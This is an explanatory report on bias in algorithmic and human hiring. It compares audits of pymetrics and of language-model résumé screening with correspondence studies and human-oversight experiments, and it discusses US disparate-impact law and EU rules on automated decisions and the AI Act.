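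The applicants were real people who had earlier completed an adding task and a game involving a loan. Human resources staff earned more if a person they chose had done more sums correctly. Participants randomly received no AI advice, advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how it graded each characteristic.

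The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, 60% of participants had said they preferred German applicants, though Germans and Italians each tended to favour their own nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in the European Commission's summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

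Although the overseers were equally likely to follow both systems, an earlier note on the same project by EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". Wilson's participants in the résumé experiment copied the software closely, but the two tasks were very different. The overseers were professionals who had just stated their own priorities, and they compared applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score. Wilson's participants had four similar candidates and little reason to reject the software's choice. Nobody gave professionals and ordinary online participants the same task, so the contrast may have little to do with expertise.

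Reviewers who ignore the software are also free to act on their own biases. In follow-up interviews and workshops, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI, apparently because they made less effort. Kaya and Bogers also cite Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, who found that recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

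### Why review improved the list in Denmark

At Jobindex, human review made the recommendations more balanced, which seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that people copied biased recommendations. The results differ partly because the baselines differ. Wilson and colleagues compared people who saw biased recommendations with people who saw none, while the Jobindex comparison was between the ranking with and without human review. The table shows both sets of results on the same scale.

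| Selection-rate ratio | AI-alone | People choosing with recommendations | Human-alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé experiment, non-white to white (high-status jobs, severe bias towards white candidates) | 0 | 0.58 | about 1 |
| Jobindex, women to men | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The Jobindex figure of 0.79 covers only the people recruiters contacted from the recommendations. In both studies, the reviewed choices were better balanced than the software's but less balanced than the choices people made without it. The human-alone figure for Jobindex, 0.81, comes from different jobs, which may explain the small gap between it and 0.79.

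The Danish recruiters still moved much further from the software's list. The ratio of 0.58 in the résumé experiment is close to 0.5, the lowest the rules allowed. At Jobindex, recruiters contacted only about six of the 100 people recommended. The candidates varied in how well they matched the job, which gave recruiters grounds for rejecting some.

Recruiters could also search beyond the list, while Wilson's participants had to fill all three places from the five résumés shown. Masking names and photographs at Jobindex may have helped too, although it would not stop someone from copying a biased ranking.

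No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. But if an employer gives reviewers a few recommended names and little time to look further, its process is closer to the résumé experiment than to Jobindex. Such an employer should not assume that its reviewers will correct the list.

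## Audits of only the algorithm or only the recruiters, and the legal tests they serve

An employer that cannot rely on reviewers to correct a shortlist may commission an audit of the software instead. Courts and regulators use such audits, as well as tests of recruiters alone, because the law mostly concerns how one selection process treats different groups. Neither shows whether the software or the recruiters would produce the more balanced shortlist for the same vacancy.

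### One vendor, 1,746 positions

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana and colleagues analysed the records of pymetrics, whose software screens applicants by how they play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

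Every group passes the four-fifths rule when all positions are pooled. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact where a group failed the rule and the difference was statistically significant. Because hundreds of tests produce false alarms, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

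| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with enough data | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough data, and 82 of those (10.62%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These 82 positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications, or 39,986. If pymetrics had recommended those applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of the applications.

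Some of the other 690 positions may also have been unbalanced. For example, if the software recommends 58% of 500 white applicants and 45% of 30 Black applicants for a job, the ratio of the two rates is 0.78, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the position is not counted as unbalanced.

The disparities arose even though the games contain no names or CVs and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. One possible reason is that a model can pass pymetrics' checks on one set of people and still have an adverse impact on the applicants a particular job attracts.

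These recommendations are not top-K shortlists. The threshold of 0.5 admitted 58% of applicants on average, and the average position drew about 2,400 applications, so a typical "recommended" group had around 1,400 people. Employers still had to choose from that group, and some asked pymetrics to divide it into "recommend" and "highly recommend", or to sort applicants into five tiers. The 20 highest scorers could be more or less balanced than the recommended group, depending on the spread of scores, so the 10.62% does not estimate the share of top-K lists that are unbalanced.

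Race is also missing for about 60% of applicants. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect it, and applicants could decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact, because they could not count applicants with no recorded race or positions where too few applicants had one. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because disparities are easiest to detect in positions with plenty of data.

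### Rejection by every employer

The pymetrics records also show how often software turns down the same person for several jobs. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Both rates are higher than they would be if the decisions for each position were independent. In a simulation, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

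The extra repeated rejections arose partly because an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days and employers sometimes shared a model. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this pattern with data from fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each firm decided independently. They suggest that the extra repetition may be specific to centralised software.

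The contrast is weaker than it looks. The researchers who sent the fictitious applications made them about equally appealing, so there were no consistently weak candidates for every firm to reject. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a type of work, so independent recruiters who judged them accurately would also reject some people repeatedly.

### Language models reading résumés

Other audits invent equally qualified candidates, vary a sign of their race or gender, and check whether a language model's answer changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way, using about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates came in pairs that were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. For each candidate, the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen.

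GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the white candidate, and in 443 only the Black one:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names

All 13 later models either favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is better evidence about current models than about a change between generations.

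Two more studies found an advantage for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used a Japanese setting, found that five models together scored résumés with women's names slightly higher than identical ones with men's names, although the difference was not significant for one model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that women were about 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

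Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, got a different result with 18 models and résumés without names. They wrote a résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore and made 40 more versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, another Malay and volunteering at a mosque. Résumés suggesting Chinese and Caucasian men did best overall, and those suggesting Malay and Indian women did worst.

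One of their tests simulates shortlisting by having the model score all 41 versions separately from 1 to 100. The versions that tie for the highest score form the shortlist. All versions have identical qualifications, so all should be shortlisted. But a typical group had a résumé on the shortlist for only about 30% of jobs, and the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed groups averaged about 6 percentage points. Rates of 33% and 27%, for example, would fit those averages and give a ratio of about 0.8.

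This is closer to a top-K list than a yes-or-no answer is, but the number of places depends on how many résumés tie. Each group also has five résumé versions per job, and the measure counts the group as reaching the top if any one of them does. A group with all five on the list counts the same as a group with one, so the measure can hide a large imbalance.

### Why the directions differ

| Study | What differs between candidates | What the model does | Whom the models favoured |
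|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Says yes or no to one candidate | White people and men (2023 model); Black people and women, or nobody (later models) |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Names | Gives scores | Women |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | Gives scores, or chooses between two | Chinese and Caucasian men |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from alignment training, in which developers teach a finished model how to behave. That would explain why later models favour Black and female names, but they did not test this. The age of the models can't explain the Singapore result, because both studies used recent models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

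The kind of signal is a more likely reason. A first name is an obvious sign of gender, and developers may have trained models not to penalize candidates for it, or even to compensate for it. Hobbies and second languages are less obvious signals. Models in the Singapore study could still identify a candidate's ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages listed, so removing names from CVs doesn't prevent the software from detecting ethnicity.

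Such details may also indicate a candidate's skills. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and Mandarin could be useful in many Singapore jobs even if the advertisement doesn't require it. Tan and colleagues left out jobs with language requirements and found similar rankings of the groups in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When they changed only the language, the version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models they tried. The robotics club therefore can't fully explain the result, but the models may still have treated Mandarin as a useful job skill.

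An audit's result also depends on the form of the model's answer. A model might score two candidates 88 and 87 and rate both as "yes", so a yes-or-no audit would find no gap. But if the employer has only a few places and sets the cutoff at 88, the second candidate is excluded every time. When a model has to choose between two résumés, it may favor whichever comes first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects. Tan and colleagues addressed the order problem by running each comparison in both orders.

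A model that is poor at judging qualifications can also appear biased. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models did not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate or reliably decline to choose between equally qualified ones. A model with no sound basis for preferring either candidate may rely on irrelevant details, and which details it uses can change with the wording of the prompt.

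An employer therefore can't infer the direction of bias in its own tool from a published audit that used a different model, prompt or country. These tests also show how a model treats equally qualified people, whereas the pymetrics figures show who passed the screening among real applicants, whose qualifications differed.

### Testing recruiters with fictitious applicants

Correspondence studies test employers in much the same way. Researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies, assign the names at random and count how often employers get in touch. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, usually eight per vacancy. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names, a ratio of about 0.92.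 The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost.

Kline and colleagues put the overall gap at 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 points for the gap within employers and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo was more biased than the companies. The model's bias was about the same as the overall gap of 2.1 points.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the name itself affected employers' decisions. It does not measure the balance of an employer's real shortlist, which also depends on who applies and their qualifications. Some of the companies probably used their own screening software, so the results probably don't reflect only human decisions.

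Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler instead studied real jobseekers on the Swiss public employment service's recruitment platform. They recorded which profiles recruiters saw and whom they contacted, then compared jobseekers whose visible characteristics were otherwise alike. They found that recruiters contacted immigrants and ethnic minorities less often. Recruiters also contacted women 7% less often than men in male-dominated occupations, and men less often than women in female-dominated ones.

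The Danish study found far larger shortfalls for women in most male-dominated fields, but its ratios compare everyone in a job category, regardless of experience. The Swiss estimates come closer to measuring how recruiters treat similar people. They still depend on the researchers capturing everything recruiters could see, and there is no ranking of the same profiles to compare with the recruiters' choices.

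### Why 10.62% minus 7% means nothing

Bommasani and colleagues mention in a footnote that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That percentage and the 10.62% at pymetrics count different things, so the 3.6 percentage point difference between them does not show that software discriminates in a larger share of positions than people do.

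| | pymetrics, 10.62% | Correspondence study, 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Real, with different abilities | Fictitious, about equally appealing |
| What counts | A selection-rate ratio below 0.8 that is statistically significant | Worse treatment because of the name |
| Share who get through | About 58% | About 23–25% |
| Jobs | Entry level to director, in many countries | Entry level, in the United States |
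| Who selects | Software | People, possibly with software |

Two methods of counting can give opposite results for the same selector. Suppose a firm selects everyone with a certain certificate and ignores names. If 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants have the certificate, the selection-rate ratio is 0.70. The pymetrics count would show adverse impact, but a correspondence study would find no discrimination.

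A second firm selects every qualified white applicant but only 90% of qualified Black applicants. If 50% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants are qualified, the selection rates are 50% for white applicants and 54% for Black applicants, a ratio of 1.08. This firm discriminates, and a large enough correspondence study would detect the discrimination, but the firm has no adverse impact on Black applicants. Both examples hold whether a person or a program does the selecting.

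The overall ratios can't settle the comparison either, because they also come from different applicants, jobs and hiring stages. They are close, at 0.90 for the software and 0.92 for the employers, but that doesn't show that the two would treat the same applicants similarly.

### Is "fairer than our recruiters" a defence?

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans intentional discrimination in hiring on grounds including race and sex. It also covers disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group and the employer cannot justify it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the government, sets out the three steps of such a case:

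1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Under these steps, an employer cannot excuse a practice by showing that the previous one was worse. It must justify software with a ratio of 0.7 even if its recruiters had a ratio of 0.5.

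The comparison with recruiters matters mainly at the third step. If recruiters would have chosen an equally good but better-balanced list, human selection is a possible alternative, and an applicant might use the Danish figures on balance to argue this. If recruiters would have chosen a worse-balanced list, the employer can rule that alternative out, but the applicant can still propose another, such as a different model. In the replay by Li and colleagues, two algorithms trained on the same company's records selected very different shares of Black and Hispanic applicants. The employer could reply that the more diverse list had a lower estimated hiring rate and was therefore not equally effective.

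Adverse impact alone does not prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory alternative, because they could not see how it developed its models.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the four-fifths rule. They cover informal interviews as well as scored tests, so the rule applies to both a recruiter's choices and the software's. If ranking applicants has a greater adverse impact than using the same score as a pass-fail screen, the employer should have enough evidence to justify the ranking itself. A vendor's evidence that people above a threshold can do the job would not necessarily justify contacting only the top 20.

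### A balanced outcome does not excuse an unbalanced stage

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected the kind of argument that an employer's shortlist doesn't matter if its final hires are balanced. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written test, then chose among those who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | – |
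| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Black candidates had the higher final promotion rate, but those who had failed the test could still sue. The Court held that the law protects individuals, and that an employer cannot make up for excluding someone with an unjustified test by treating other members of that person's group favourably.

A software shortlist that excludes everyone below the Kth place works like the test in *Teal*. Even if an employer hires men and women at equal rates from a pool, a woman whom the software left out can challenge the shortlist. The case is less clear when recruiters read the ranking, keep some names and search for others, as they do at Jobindex. Title VII lets an applicant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. The elements are easier to separate if the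 employer keeps the original ranking.

Title VII also limits how an employer can respond to an imbalance it finds. Since 1991, it has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. It is debatable whether a CV ranking counts as such a test, but reserving places or taking the highest-scoring men and women separately carries an obvious legal risk.

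Throwing out the results can be unlawful too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was intentional discrimination, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. It is safer to compare models and fix problems before using one to select real applicants.

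### The federal government's retreat

The Trump administration has largely turned against disparate-impact enforcement. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The EEOC then took down 2023 guidance encouraging employers to check AI tools for adverse impact, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports.

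In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. It also interpreted the three steps in employers' favour. It presumed that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and held that only an irrational or arbitrary practice would fail the second step. In its view, applicants must show that the specific practice caused the disparity and that their alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account. On this reading, an employer would seldom have to produce much evidence to justify a ranking.

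The opinion also treats even a neutral-looking action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that adopted software because it selected more Black applicants than recruiters did could therefore have trouble defending that motive, while one that adopted it for its accuracy would not. Under the opinion, disparate impact law also protects majority groups. Men could therefore bring a disparate impact claim over the interview tool that Avery and colleagues tested, which selected men at about 0.65 times the rate of women.

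The opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. It leaves private lawsuits and state law in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The same month, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao and colleagues recount.

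The federal government is moving to rescind the Guidelines. Its personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its own hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected that the EEOC would issue a final rule rescinding them in November 2026, effective January 2027. The EEOC does not appear to have issued that rule by early December. Even after a rescission, the three steps would remain in Title VII and *Teal* would remain a precedent.

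### What New York City's audits calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The employer must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score and then uses the share of each group above it:

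impact ratio = share of the group above the median / highest such share of any group

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. The audit also doesn't cover recruiters' choices.

The median is a poor guide to a short list. In the earlier example of equally spread scores with women's average 0.3 standard deviations below men's, a pool with equal numbers of both has a ratio of women's rate to men's of 0.79 for scoring above the median but only 0.48 for reaching the top 2%. An employer that contacts the top 20 people out of 1,000 would publish the ratio of 0.79, although the ratio for the people it contacts is 0.48.

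The city's rules also allow audits based on data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the official example appears to merge all of this data. Merging is how pymetrics can have a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants despite adverse impact in 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend separate calculations for each position.

Many employers never calculate anything, because the law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that gives a recruiter the final say may conclude that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking.

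### Acting without review in Europe

European law deals more directly with selection by AI alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Rejecting applicants because they rank below Kth place would normally qualify. It is less clear whether passing over someone in a CV database would, since that person never applied.

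Exceptions apply to decisions that are based on explicit consent, authorised by national or EU law, or necessary to enter into a contract. Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, which may need automation to draw up a shortlist. That argument would be harder to make for 200 applications. An employer that relies on consent or contractual necessity must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

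Having a person make the final decision doesn't always avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. By analogy, a vendor's ranking could fall under Article 22 if an employer nearly always follows it. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that let employers make more decisions by software alone. Employers must still offer similar safeguards, and the restrictions are tighter for sensitive data such as ethnicity.

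The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design it so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each shortlist. Giving someone the title of overseer also does not guarantee real oversight, since participants in the résumé experiment closely followed biased recommendations.

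Neither law sets a selection-rate ratio. Discrimination claims in the EU fall under separate equality directives, which treat a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Evidence that software is fairer than recruiters could help an employer show that the software is appropriate, but not that it is necessary if a less harmful model would work as well.

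Article 22 already applies, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk recruitment software probably do not bind employers in December 2026. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay appears to have gone through, but employers would need to check the current text of the Act before relying on the later date.
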